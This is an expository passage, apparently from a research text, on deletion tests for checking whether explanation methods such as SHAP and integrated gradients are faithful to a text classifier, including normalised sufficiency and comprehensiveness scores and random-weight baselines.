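Deletion tests remove particular words and measure whether the classifier's output changes. Labels can't measure this, so deletion tests are the natural check on whether a classifier relies on the labelled words. Their main weakness is that removing words creates unnatural texts.

Several methods can limit this problem, but each has a drawback. Madsen and colleagues told the models that redacted words might occur, which works only for classifiers that follow instructions. Carton and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts reduced to their rationales so that such texts were no longer unusual, but this produces a different classifier from the one being explained. Replacing a word with another that fits the sentence keeps the text natural, but the result depends on the replacement. Deleting an equal number of random words helps estimate how much damage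 any deletion does.

Deletion tests also need to account for the classifier's default answer. Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that a comment is harmless, 0.91 given only the rationale, 0.94 without the rationale, and 0.90 for an empty text. The rationale alone loses only 0.04, which looks excellent, but even no words at all lose only 0.05. Carton and colleagues rescale both measures by this largest expected drop:

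normalised sufficiency = 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.20

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.01/0.05 = 0.20

Higher is better on both scales, and the rationale is nearly useless. In the data, the correction removed most of the apparent sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments. These rationales usually contained no words.

Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance, as ranked by each explanation method, until the prediction changed. For BERT on full-length film reviews, they had to remove 10% of the tokens with SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with the gradient and 58% in random order. But all these methods also beat random order when the classifier's upper layers had random weights, and on short reviews SHAP needed only about half as many deletions as random order. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure and recommend comparing deletion scores with those of an untrained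 classifier.

That comparison is useful, but the result isn't necessarily a fault in the methods. An untrained classifier still computes some function of the words, and a faithful method should find the words that affect it. When the weights are random and contain no information about the task, agreement with human labels should disappear, but a faithful method can still get a good deletion score.

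Researchers can use deletion tests to select the texts on which agreement with labels is most informative. They would keep a text only if removing its labelled words changes the prediction and removing the same number of random words usually doesn't. On these texts, a method that marks none of the labelled words has probably missed something the classifier used. The selection doesn't show that every labelled word mattered, or that no unlabelled word did. It also discards texts in which unlabelled words repeat the evidence in the labelled ones, so researchers should report the score together with the share of texts they kept.
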